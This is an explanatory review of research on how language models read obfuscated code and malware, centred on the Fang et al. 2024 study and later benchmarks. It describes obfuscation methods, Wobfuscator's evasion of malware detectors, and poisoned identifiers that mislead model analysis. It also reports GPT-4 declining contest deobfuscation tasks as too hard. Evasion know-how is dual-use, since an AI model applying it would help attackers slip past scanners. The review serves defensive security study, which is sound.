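# How well language models analyse obfuscated code and malware: the Fang et al. 2024 study and later tests

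## What the study asked and how it measured the answers

Code analysis means examining a program's code to find out what it does and whether it is faulty or harmful. Programmers do it to catch bugs before release. Security analysts do it to decide whether an unknown file is malware and, if so, what it steals or breaks. Sometimes the analyst has the source code, the text that a programmer wrote. Often the analyst has only a binary, the compiled form that the machine runs. Working out what a program does without its source is called reverse engineering. A decompiler helps by turning the binary back into approximate source code, usually without the original names of functions and variables.

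Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Deobfuscation turns obfuscated code back into readable code that behaves the same. Malware authors obfuscate to get past scanners and to slow analysts down. Ordinary software firms do it because a phone app or a web page delivers its code to every user, including competitors and people who want to publish a doctored copy.

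Legitimate developers very commonly obfuscate their code. Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, ran a classifier over 548,967 Android apps and found about 56% of them obfuscated. The share was about 66% for apps last updated in 2023 and about 93% among the 1,000 top-ranked apps. On apps from outside its training data, the classifier missed some obfuscated apps but flagged none of the 29 unobfuscated ones, so the true share is, if anything, higher. An analyst therefore can't treat obfuscation as a sign that code is malicious, and still has to work out what the code does.

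Large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and code, looked like a cheap way to do some of that work. *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Fang, Miao and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do it. The eleven researchers, from the University of California, Davis and Temple University, posted a preprint in October 2023, revised it in March 2024 and presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium that August. They asked whether language models understand source code, and whether they can understand code that is obfuscated or otherwise hard to read. They counted a model as understanding code if it correctly described what the program does or, in one experiment, wrote a readable version that still worked.

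(A different paper also goes by "Fang et al. 2024" in debates about AI and hacking: Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, tested agents that break into websites, and that is the work that the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) cites under the name.)

### "Hello World" after obfuscation

To show what a model is up against, Fang and colleagues print a tiny JavaScript program before and after obfuscation. The original defines a function and calls it:

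```
function hi() {
  console.log("Hello World!");
}
hi();
```

They ran it through JavaScript Obfuscator, an open-source tool also known as Obfuscator.IO. This is a realistic choice because malware developers use it more than any other JavaScript obfuscator, according to *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing Google's own deobfuscation system.

The output is a dense block of code full of names like `_0x1ec3`. The tool has moved the program's strings into an array of 14 items. Two come from the original program, "Hello World!" at position 9 and "log" at position 13, counting from 0. (The tool could turn `log` into a string because JavaScript accepts `console["log"]` in place of `console.log`.) The other twelve are filler such as `259790KgLPlj`, a number followed by random letters.

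The function `hi` now has two calls to a string-fetching function in place of its message, one with the argument 0x91 and one with 0x8d. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, so these are 145 and 141. The fetching function subtracts 0x8d from its argument and returns the array item at the resulting position, which is 4 for 0x91 and 0 for 0x8d.

In the array as printed, though, position 4 holds `18SFCPKB` and position 0 holds `259790KgLPlj`. Anyone who stops here gets `console["18SFCPKB"]("259790KgLPlj")`, which is nonsense. What's missing is a loop that runs before `hi` does. It reads the leading numbers of twelve array items, combines them into a checksum and compares the result with a target, 0x52a68, which is 338,536. If the two differ, it moves the first item of the array to the end and tries again. After nine moves the calculation comes out like this:

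```
  -5 × (121610/2) - 145716/3 + (1701952/4) × (5/5) + 2032200/6
  + (35/7) × (297688/8) - (18/9) × (259790/10) - (142417/11) × (192/12)

= -304025 - 48572 + 425488 + 338700 + 186055 - 51958 - 207152
= 338536
```

When the loop stops, "Hello World!" has moved to position 0 and "log" to position 4, so the call inside `hi` is again equivalent to `console["log"]("Hello World!")`.

A reader could have guessed what this program does, because both strings are visible near the word `console` and there isn't much else the program could be doing. But guessing quickly becomes less reliable as programs grow. In the test files of Jiang and colleagues, the Google system restored 945 strings per file on average. With that many, a reader who sees the word "cookies" in the array can infer that the program may use cookies, but not where or why. To find out, the reader has to calculate which string each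 call retrieves from the offset and the number of rotations, and an error of a single place puts the wrong string into every call. Jiang and colleagues considered language models too unreliable at exact arithmetic for this step, so their system uses the model only to find the string-handling functions, then executes those functions in an isolated environment.

The models in the 2024 study received the code as text. A model could summarise an obfuscated program correctly by working through the arithmetic or by guessing from the strings that were still legible.

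### The models and the programs

The study tested five models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 came from OpenAI, and GPT-4 was one of the most advanced general models of the time. Meta's LLaMA-2-13B was a medium-sized model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Code-LLaMA-2-13B-Instruct was a related model that Meta had trained further on code. StarChat-Beta was an open-source coding assistant with 16 billion parameters. The prompt for explanations was "Analyze the code and tell me what it does."

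For the question about ordinary source code, Fang and colleagues collected programs written in JavaScript, Python and C. JavaScript and Python were the two most used languages on the code-hosting site GitHub, and C represented lower-level programming.

- The JavaScript set combined Octane 2.0, a suite of programs for testing how fast browsers run JavaScript, with a list of small practical applications such as a password generator.
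- The Python set came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from public projects.
- The C set combined eight classic performance benchmarks, among them CoreMark, Dhrystone and Linpack, with solutions to 104 programming exercises. The exercise collection, POJ-104, holds many solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one at random.

The files ranged from a few lines to more than 10,000. Scripts removed all comments so that models could not copy plain-English descriptions of the code, but kept the names of functions and variables. All of this material was public, so a model's training data may have included it or code much like it, a problem known as contamination.

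For the question about obfuscated code, the researchers obfuscated each of the JavaScript programs in five ways. Four use JavaScript Obfuscator. Its default setting replaces names with meaningless ones, hides strings in an array and compresses the code, as in the "Hello World" example. The other three settings each add one thing to the default, and the tool's documentation, the *Options Reference*, has short examples of all of them.

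Dead code injection adds blocks that never run. In the documentation's example, a command to print "abc" becomes a choice between two branches. The program fetches two five-letter strings from the array, `yZgAj` and `NMIhC`, and compares them. They differ, so the real command runs and the decoy in the other branch doesn't. The branches look equally plausible until the reader looks up the two strings.

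Control flow flattening hides the order in which a program's steps run. The example starts with seven steps in sequence: an addition, then commands that print the numbers 1 to 6. The tool puts each step into a numbered block, shuffles the blocks and wraps them in a loop. A string, `4|0|6|5|3|2|1`, gives the order in which the loop runs them. A reader has to follow the string to recover the original sequence, because the shuffled code lists the commands to print 1, 6, 5 and 4, then the addition, then the commands to print 3 and 2.

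String splitting is much simpler. It cuts a string such as "abcdefg" into "ab", "cd", "ef" and "g". The program joins the pieces again when it runs, so searching the code for the whole string finds nothing.

Unlike the others, the remaining scheme, Wobfuscator, moves parts of the program into another language. That language is WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. It has only four basic data types, all numbers, so text has to be stored in its memory as bytes. *Wobfuscator*, by Romano, Lehmann and colleagues, uses this to hide the parts of a script that malware detectors look for. For example, the JavaScript command `eval`, which executes text as code, often makes a script look suspicious. Wobfuscator stores the letters of "eval" as bytes in a WebAssembly module, and the script reads them back and calls the command, so its name never appears in the JavaScript.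 Wobfuscator can hide arrays of numbers the same way. For an if-statement, the script puts each branch in a function and passes both functions to the module, which calls one of them. Wobfuscator handles loops similarly.

JavaScript has complex objects, error handling and code that writes more code while running. WebAssembly has no equivalent for much of this, so Romano and colleagues call a full translation practically impossible. Their tool changes only the parts of a script whose behaviour it can preserve. They ran 2,017 tests on six popular JavaScript libraries after obfuscation and saw no change. The transformation had a large effect on four detectors that had learned to recognise malicious scripts, which then caught 18%, 63%, 18% and 0% of them. These detectors relied on statistical features of the code, and it was an open question whether a language model, which can at least try to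 follow what the code does, would do better.

All five schemes are automatic and leave regular traces, so Fang and colleagues also tested models on less uniform code, written by hand for the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC). The first goal in the contest's *Suggestions for visitors* is to write the most obscure C program within the rules, and some winners arrange their source code as a picture. The researchers took 100 winning programs from the contests since 2011 and had the models deobfuscate each one and produce a readable new version, a harder task than explaining the code. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took this test.

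### From answers to scores

The explanations were hard to score because nobody had written down the right answers. The original files had at most a few dozen lines of comments, too little to compare a full explanation against. So the researchers built their own ground truth (the answers treated as correct when a model is scored) from GPT-4's output.

Fang et al. first had GPT-4 explain the unobfuscated programs. Four graduate students in computer science or electrical engineering, each with more than five years of programming experience, then compared each explanation with the code and marked it correct if it matched what the program did. They cross-checked one another's labels to limit individual bias. The share marked correct is GPT-4's accuracy on unobfuscated code. The correct explanations then served as the ground truth for judging the other four models' explanations of the unobfuscated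 programs and every explanation of the obfuscated ones. Reusing them for obfuscated code makes sense in principle, because obfuscation doesn't change what a program does, so a correct description of the original should still apply.

Fang and colleagues compared each new explanation with the approved one in three ways.

Cosine similarity treats the two texts as lists of numbers, for instance counts of the words in them. If A and B are the two lists, the score is

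```
cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)
```

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom corrects for the lists' lengths. Texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. With plain word counts, two good explanations in different words can get a low score, and the researchers considered the measure coarse.

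The next measure uses BERT, an older language model from Google, to rate how close two texts are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. Unlike a measure based on word counts, it can give credit for a paraphrase. Fang and colleagues identify the software in their conference slides as the open-source package semantic-text-similarity.

For the last comparison, GPT-4 served as a model judge, a language model used to score another model's answers. It received the two descriptions without the code and answered yes or no to whether they seemed to describe programs with roughly similar functions, with a brief justification. The share of yes answers is the study's accuracy figure for every model on obfuscated code and for every model except GPT-4 on clear code. This figure measures agreement with an approved explanation. When GPT-4 was under test, it had written both the answer and the reference that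 it then compared as judge.

For the contest programs, the researchers instead checked whether the model produced any code, whether that code compiled, and whether the compiled program gave the correct output.

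## Results on clear and obfuscated code

The four students judged GPT-4's explanations correct for 97.4% of the unobfuscated programs, and for more than 95% in each of the three languages. For obfuscated JavaScript, Fang and colleagues report 87%, but GPT-4 judged those explanations itself.

GPT-4 made few mistakes on clear code. In one case, a Python file of stock-market utilities imported numpy and matplotlib, libraries for calculations and charts, and GPT-4 wrongly listed pandas as a third. The researchers suspect it added pandas because the three libraries appear together so often in its training data.

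GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 on clear code, but the three smaller models produced very little usable output. LLaMA-2-13B often repeated the question or changed it into a different one, such as one about the code's vulnerabilities. All three tended to respond to long files by returning part of the code without explaining it. They did this most of the time on obfuscated programs, so the researchers left them out of the remaining comparisons.

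The two GPT models performed only slightly worse on code obfuscated with JavaScript Obfuscator's default setting. Fang and colleagues think the order of execution and the strings that remained legible gave the models enough information. GPT-3.5's performance dropped more when the tool also flattened the control flow, injected dead code or split strings.

Wobfuscator caused a large drop for both models. The paper shows the drop only in a bar chart and gives no number in the text. Neither model deciphered the WebAssembly, so they could not work out what the hidden parts of a script did.

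Both models stayed accurate on small web applications. Most of the wrong explanations came from longer files, where the models, especially GPT-3.5, more often answered that they needed more information. A test set made up of long programs would therefore probably give a figure lower than 87%.

### Rebuilding the contest programs

The models did far worse when they had to produce working code. GPT-3.5 produced new versions of all 100 winning programs from the obfuscation contest, of which about 20 compiled and 8 ran correctly. GPT-4 produced code for 76, of which 19 compiled and 4 ran correctly.

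GPT-4 did worse partly because it declined more often, replying that the code was obfuscated and would take a lot of expert work. The programs it declined had complicated logic or an odd layout, and the researchers used two files to test which mattered. They changed the variable names and scrambled the layout of an ordinary exercise solution until a person could hardly read it, but GPT-4 still explained and restored it. Then they gave a winning entry from a 2011 contest a normal layout, and GPT-4 still declined. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models fail only on complex logic. Two files are weak evidence for that, and the models also failed when Wobfuscator moved code into another format.

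Of the same 100 programs, GPT-3.5 solved 8 and GPT-4 solved 4, but these numbers are too small to show that the older model is better. The comparison depends only on programs that one model solved and the other didn't. The evidence for GPT-3.5 would be strongest if it solved all four of GPT-4's programs and four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four extra successes would fall to the same model one time in eight. GPT-4's code was more readable and used meaningful names more often.

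Describing a program is easier than rebuilding it because a description can leave things out. In an example from *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025), a later test of JavaScript deobfuscation, the original program joins three items of its input in the order 2, 0, 1. A model misread the obfuscated numbers and wrote a version that joins them in the order 1, 0, 2. The description "joins three items of the input" would fit both programs, but the rebuilt one gives the wrong output. Most of the code that the models wrote for the contest programs failed to compile.

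The contest programs were also much stranger than the obfuscated JavaScript. Because both the task and the code differed, the gap between 87% and 4% doesn't show how much harder rebuilding is.

### What the scores can bear

The ten-point gap between 97.4% for clear code and 87% for obfuscated code doesn't measure the effect of obfuscation, because the two results differ in languages and grading. The 97.4% covers C, Python and JavaScript, and people who read the code judged the answers. The 87% covers only JavaScript, and the model judge required just a rough match, so a vague answer could pass.

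Using GPT-4's own descriptions as ground truth favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 wherever the score rewards similar wording. GPT-4 may also have judged its own answers leniently. Programs that GPT-4 misunderstood in their clear form had no approved description and were presumably excluded. This has only a small effect, because GPT-4 explained over 95% of the clear JavaScript correctly. Counting every missing program as a failure would lower the 87% to about 83% at worst (0.95 × 0.87).

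The cosine scores can't be used to judge how accurate the answers were, because even correct answers scored close to zero. The scores stayed below 0.04 on clear code, even for GPT-3.5, whose answers the judge mostly accepted, and were lower still on obfuscated code. Two English descriptions of the same program share words like "the" and "function", so a score based on plain word counts should be much higher than 0.04. The paper doesn't explain how it converted the texts to numbers, so the cause of the low scores is unclear.

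There is a further problem with the 87%. It already stood in the October 2023 preprint, in which Fang and colleagues tested only the four schemes from JavaScript Obfuscator. The final paper added Wobfuscator, reported a large drop under it, and kept the same 87%. If the 87% was an average over four schemes, adding a much worse fifth should have pulled it down. Suppose GPT-4 scored 40% under Wobfuscator (a made-up figure):

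```
(4 × 87 + 40) / 5 = 77.6
```

The researchers may have rerun everything and landed on the same number, but the safer reading is that 87% describes the four milder schemes.

Fang and colleagues caution that the judge "is also not reliable and requires manual work to calibrate", especially when the descriptions contain pieces of code.

The paper also addresses the concern that the models had seen the test programs in training. GPT-4 had clearly seen some, since it named Twitter as the developer of one project although the word appeared nowhere in the code, and it recognised a copy of jQuery, a widely used JavaScript library. The researchers reply that they scored detailed explanations, which a model is more likely to work out from the code than to recall from training. The final version adds that GPT-4 also explained a browser extension newer than its training data. These are fair points,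 but the extension is only one small project, and the web is full of explanations of jQuery. Recognising the contest programs didn't help much. GPT-4 identified 22 of them as contest entries, against 2 for GPT-3.5, but got details such as the year and author wrong.

### Running the code instead of judging it

Chen and colleagues had models rewrite obfuscated programs, then ran the results instead of asking a model to judge them. They started with 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming problems, each with test inputs and known outputs. They used JavaScript Obfuscator to apply seven kinds of obfuscation, singly and in combination, producing 36,260 programs. They checked the syntax of each rewritten program with a parser and used the test inputs to see whether it still behaved the same.

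For programs with a single kind of obfuscation, an average of 2.76% of the six models' rewrites failed on syntax and 37.40% failed on execution, but the results varied widely between models. The table also gives the simplification score, which is the percentage by which a rewrite reduced the number of operators and operands in the obfuscated code.

| Model or tool | Passed execution tests | Simplification |
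|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 93.4% | 38% |
| Codestral, 22B parameters | 84.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 64.3% | 27% |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 60.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.7% | 20% |
| Mistral, 7B | 30.0% | 25% |
| JS-deobfuscator (rule-based) | 84.0% | 2% |
| Synchrony (rule-based) | 83.5% | 22% |

Five of the six models are small, and all six are old by late-2026 standards, so the 37.40% is weak evidence of how a leading model would do now. GPT-4o still beat both rule-based tools on correctness. Most of the tools' failures came from one kind of obfuscation, "self-defending" code that stops working if reformatted. Only 2 of the 1,298 programs obfuscated this way passed, while the tools passed nearly everything else.

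The models simplified code better than the tools on average, and often restored sensible names, which the tools can't do. But the simplification score counts any rewrite with valid syntax, so a model gets credit even for deleting a line the code needs to work.

Hidden strings were the hardest single obfuscation for the models, with an average pass rate of 47%, compared with 79% for code that the tool had only compacted. That fits the "Hello World" example, where recovering a string takes exact arithmetic. Pass rates were much lower when obfuscations were combined. With six kinds at once, GPT-4o passed 20% of the time and the other models about 2%.

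GPT-4o's 93.4% shows that a model one generation after GPT-4 could usually rebuild short programs after one automatic transformation. The failure on the contest winners therefore doesn't mean that models of that era couldn't rebuild code at all.

### Comparison with people

These scores don't show how well a person would have done. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) the same tasks that 50 computer science undergraduates had attempted in an earlier study. Each task was to give the exact output of a Python or JavaScript function of fewer than 15 lines for a given input. There were 20 functions, each in five versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models.

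| Version of the code | All students | Most experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Flattened control flow | 34.2 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Meaningless names and flattened control flow | 31.1 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

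The best model, trained to reason step by step before it answers, beat the student average on every version. Its scores are probably too low because they average over many prompts, including some that cut the answer short. Five other models never scored above 24%. The four reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other three showed almost no such pattern.

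Undergraduates aren't malware analysts, so this doesn't show that a small model can match a professional. On code with misleading names, the best model scored 12 points lower than on the original code, while the most experienced students scored higher. The students' 55.6% comes from a subset of 50 people and could be partly luck, but the model's loss is consistent with a good deal of other evidence.

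### How much models rely on names

GPT-4 already used names as clues in the 2024 study. It recognised some programs as performance tests only because a variable was called "Benchmark". People sensibly do the same, but this method works poorly when names are missing or wrong.

An early study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tested a small model built for code search rather than a chatbot. When every name in a set of Java functions was replaced, the model's score for finding the right function from a description fell from 70% to 17%.

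Larger models also do worse on obfuscated code, though their scores drop less than those of smaller models. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise a Minesweeper game written in Python. It recognised the game from the code with its original names, but after renaming it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Across a set of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes (bundles of related functions) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while the score of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming contests, where names are short and uninformative anyway, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

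GPT-4o judged these summaries, so the earlier doubts apply. But Le, Pham and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which can be scored without a judge. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7% when names in the code were replaced with strings of near-identical characters.

One reason seems to be that familiar names help a model recall answers it has seen before. The researchers changed the inputs of well-known test programs so that the correct output changed too. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old, now wrong, output for 9 of the contest programs with their original names, 5 with look-alike names and 3 with misleading names. This weakens Fang and colleagues' reply on memorised code, since their clear programs kept all their names.

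Misleading names reduce models' accuracy more than missing ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models a piece of code and two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to an unrelated program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and just as often when placeholders like "var0" replaced the names. When the code carried names taken from the unrelated program, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. These are old models, the newest from 2024, but changes to the prompt and further training didn't remove the effect.

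The effect has limits. Shen and colleagues also asked models to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, where the surrounding code settled the answer, and false names made no reliable difference. Similarly, the 2026 paper *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* reports that giving identifiers random names reduced the share of implementations of well-known algorithms that models recognised by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

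Removing descriptive names can lead a model to read the code properly. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example in which a model, given a function called "binomialCoefficient", answers from the textbook formula. After obfuscation, it works through the branches and the loop and still gets the right answer. On average, though, obfuscation lowered the accuracy of the four small open models in the study by about 6 to 12 points, on true-or-false questions where guessing scores 50%.

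*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names in the code it reconstructed. An analyst who reads that code may then trust a false name that the obfuscator planted. The 2024 study doesn't show how GPT-4 would have handled such names, because none of its five schemes deliberately introduced them.

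## Malware in the study and in security work since

Fang and colleagues also tested the GPT models on four real projects, three of them malware. The models mostly described the code correctly. They made more mistakes when deciding whether it was malicious or what the whole program was for.

### The four projects

KratosKnife is a set of Python scripts for running a botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's control. For comparison, the researchers chose librarian, a harmless browser extension that searches bookmarks and was too new to be in GPT-4's training data. They removed the comments and gave GPT-4 one file at a time, along with its answer about the previous file. Then they showed GPT-4 each of its explanations and asked whether there was any potentially malicious behaviour.

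GPT-4 explained every function in both projects correctly and flagged the harmful KratosKnife files. For example, it identified the botnet's check for a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which analysts often run malware. But it also flagged some utility functions that encrypt code files with a key. It described them as replacing the files on disk, although its own explanation was that the encrypted code goes into separate files.

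Fang and colleagues report no false alarm on librarian, a bookmark search. This was an easy test because searching bookmarks has little in common with what malware does. A harmless encryption tool would have been a better test.

The next sample was an Android app that steals text messages. A decompiler turned it into 908 files with about 250,000 lines of code, and the harmful code is in three of them. When a user signs up, the app asks for a phone number and, if the number is Iranian, requests permission to read and send text messages. It connects to a particular web address, and when a message containing a trigger phrase arrives, it sends the text to a website.

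GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both described these steps correctly, but neither flagged anything as malicious when the researchers showed them the three descriptions separately. When the researchers joined the descriptions, GPT-4 raised an alert but GPT-3.5 still didn't.

When GPT-3.5 described the message-reading file, it wrote only that a class named `connect` will "perform some action" with the phone number and the text. Many legitimate apps also ask for a phone number, read a text message (to pick up a login code, for example) or contact a server, so the theft is visible only to someone who sees that the message leaves the phone. The researchers already knew which three files to join. An analyst with 908 explanations, nearly all of harmless code, would have to find those three first, so GPT-4 succeeded at only the last part of the job.

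The last sample was WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hospitals and large companies in 2017. Its decompiled code had about 11,000 lines of C, with names like `function_401000`. The researchers used only GPT-3.5 on it, pasting in a few functions at a time and cutting long functions into pieces of 200 to 500 lines.

GPT-3.5 found that the program tests whether it can connect to port 445, the network port WannaCry uses to spread. It flagged the name of a service the program creates, `mssecsvc2.0`, as an imitation of a Microsoft security service. It also found that the program tries to open a strange web address and continues only if the attempt fails.

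GPT-3.5's interpretation was weaker. It took the web address for a connectivity test, but the address is WannaCry's kill switch, and a researcher slowed the outbreak in 2017 by registering it. GPT-3.5 treated the service as a disguise, whereas Microsoft's report links it to the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploits. Partway through one long function, GPT-3.5 replied that the code for two jump targets was missing, although the researchers had pasted that code a few messages earlier. Overall, it concluded that this was a complex program, possibly some kind of Windows service, and that it needed more context.

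These cases don't show that models do much worse on malware. They are a handful of samples without a score, so they can't be compared with the 87% for obfuscated JavaScript. The code was also fairly readable. KratosKnife was ordinary Python, and WannaCry had lost its names but still contained revealing strings such as the service name and the web address. XLoader would be a much harder test. It has several layers of encryption, and its developers change it so often that published research quickly goes out of date, according to Check Point Research's *Generative AI for Reverse Engineering*.

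The cases don't prove that the models were good at analysing malware either, because the models may have seen both samples in training. WannaCry is one of the best-documented pieces of malware, and KratosKnife was public on GitHub. GPT-3.5 never names WannaCry in the answers the paper prints, which is some evidence that it was reading the code. A model can also combine recall with real analysis. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions. For one of the two puzzle collections, the models could reproduce answers from the puzzle's description alone, without the binary. Most of their solutions still survived superficial changes to the puzzles.

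### Describing, classifying and explaining

Describing code means saying what a function or file does. Classifying means deciding whether a program is malicious. Explaining an attack means working out how the parts of a program combine to do harm, including what sets it off and where the stolen data goes. In 2024 the GPT models were good at describing code and struggled mostly with classifying programs and explaining attacks.

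Much newer models can still describe code correctly and classify it wrongly. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) in open-source network programs and gave the binaries to AI agents, which are models that can run tools by themselves. One backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it runs commands, but classified this as probably a normal feature of the program without checking where the commands came from. GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake with KratosKnife's encryption functions.

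The low scores on *CyberSOCEval*, a benchmark from Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, come from a different kind of work. To build its malware part, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, ran malware in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, and recorded what it did. The models received those records, not the code, and answered 609 multiple-choice questions about them. They had to select every correct option and no wrong one. They managed this for 23% to 34% of the questions, while random guessing would succeed 0.63% of the time. (These are the corrected figures. An outside team found a bug in the scoring code, and the researchers updated the results in October 2025.)

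A score of 34% doesn't mean that a model misreads two thirds of malicious code. The test gave no partial credit, so some answers marked wrong may still have been useful. The models also predate GPT-5 and Claude 4. But one result is relevant to the 2024 cases. Shortening the sandbox reports barely changed the scores, so the amount of text wasn't what held these models back.

### Error rates on verdicts

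Microsoft has published error rates for classifying files that its own tools couldn't handle. Project Ire, a prototype agent announced in August 2025, takes a file with no information about its origin, reverse-engineers it with decompilers and other tools, and decides whether it is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives results for two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Recall is the share of all malicious files that the system flags.

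| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The hard files are the more interesting test because they were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have recalled published reports about them, and because no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify them. Project Ire missed about three quarters of the malware among them.

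The precision of 0.89 also needs care, because it depends on how much of the test set was malicious. The other figures give that share, p:

```
0.26p / (0.26p + 0.04 × (1 - p)) = 0.89
p ≈ 0.55
```

So a little over half of the files were malware. Suppose that the same system, with the same error rates, examined a stream of files of which only 1% were malicious:

```
(0.26 × 0.01) / (0.26 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06
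```

About 94% of its alerts would then be false. A 4% false-alarm rate is tolerable for checking files that already look suspicious, but far too high for scanning everything on a computer. Grabowski and colleagues expect practical malware detection to need a rate below 0.001%.

In their backdoor test, the models raised false alarms on clean binaries 28% of the time, and the best model in their February 2026 article found 49% of the backdoors. Some models raise far fewer false alarms than others. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% and flagged 17% of the clean programs. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a model that raised no false alarms could easily have a true rate of several percent. The newest models on the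 leaderboard date from early 2026, and later ones may do much better.

Project Ire's design addresses the KratosKnife mistake. It records the evidence for each conclusion, and a separate tool checks the claims in the final report against that record and statements from human experts. In one test the system misidentified a function as a defence against debugging, and the checking tool marked the claim as unsupported. This kind of check should also catch contradictions, such as a claim that a program overwrites files right after an explanation that it doesn't. But it can't detect malware that the system missed, which was the bigger problem on the hard files.

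### Putting the pieces together

Models still have the problem that the message stealer exposed. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 255 Android apps, 230 of them malware, and compared the output with professional analysts' reports. Over 58% of the errors occurred because the models missed the decisive evidence or failed to connect scattered evidence into an attack. When the researchers left out information about which functions call which, the models' scores for linking code to malicious behaviour fell by up to 25%.

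Longer context fixes part of this. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens per line, the WannaCry file is about 110,000 tokens long and the message stealer about 2.5 million. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a study that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context of 2 million tokens. That is enough to take in all of WannaCry at once, without cutting its functions into pieces. The message stealer would still not fit, and most of its code is harmless. Grabowski and colleagues saw agents use up their whole context on harmless libraries while the backdoor was in another part of the binary.

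The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) has a simpler remedy for forgetting. Its analysis plugin stores the explanation of each function, along with any corrections by the analyst, and sends them all with every new request. GPT-3.5 would have received its earlier notes on WannaCry this way, but those notes wouldn't have helped with the two jump targets, which it had left out.

Tools help more when they let the model follow the program's structure. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the 2024 stealer. An Android app reads an incoming text message, packs it into a request and queues the request for Android to send later. No function that reads the message calls the sending function directly, so a tool that only follows calls can stop at the queue and miss the theft.

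In their system, Malaika, one model investigates suspicious functions using tools that summarise a function, summarise its class or find its callers. Another model reviews the evidence. The researchers compared the attack techniques each system reported for 20 malware samples with those documented for the samples' families. The table gives totals, averaged over three runs.

| System | Documented techniques found | Other techniques reported |
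|---|---|---|
| Malaika, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 37 |
| Malaika with plain file browsing in place of its tools | 42 | 121 |
| Malaika without the reviewer | 78 | 40 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 |
| Claude Code, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and a malware-analysis guide | 41 | 209 |

Removing the tools greatly reduced performance, while removing the AI reviewer made almost no difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found more than twice as many documented techniques as Malaika but also made about three times as many unsupported claims. Qian and colleagues stress that the software around the model matters, and the first two rows support this. The model also matters a lot, because Claude Code did far worse with DeepSeek than with Opus.

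Some of the "other" techniques may be real, because the reference lists describe whole families rather than individual samples. Others are mistakes, such as a technique number that doesn't exist, which Claude Code cited for one spyware sample. For the same sample, it also inferred from the app's requests for access to messages, contacts and the camera that the app was seizing administrator rights.

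### Rebuilding a backdoor

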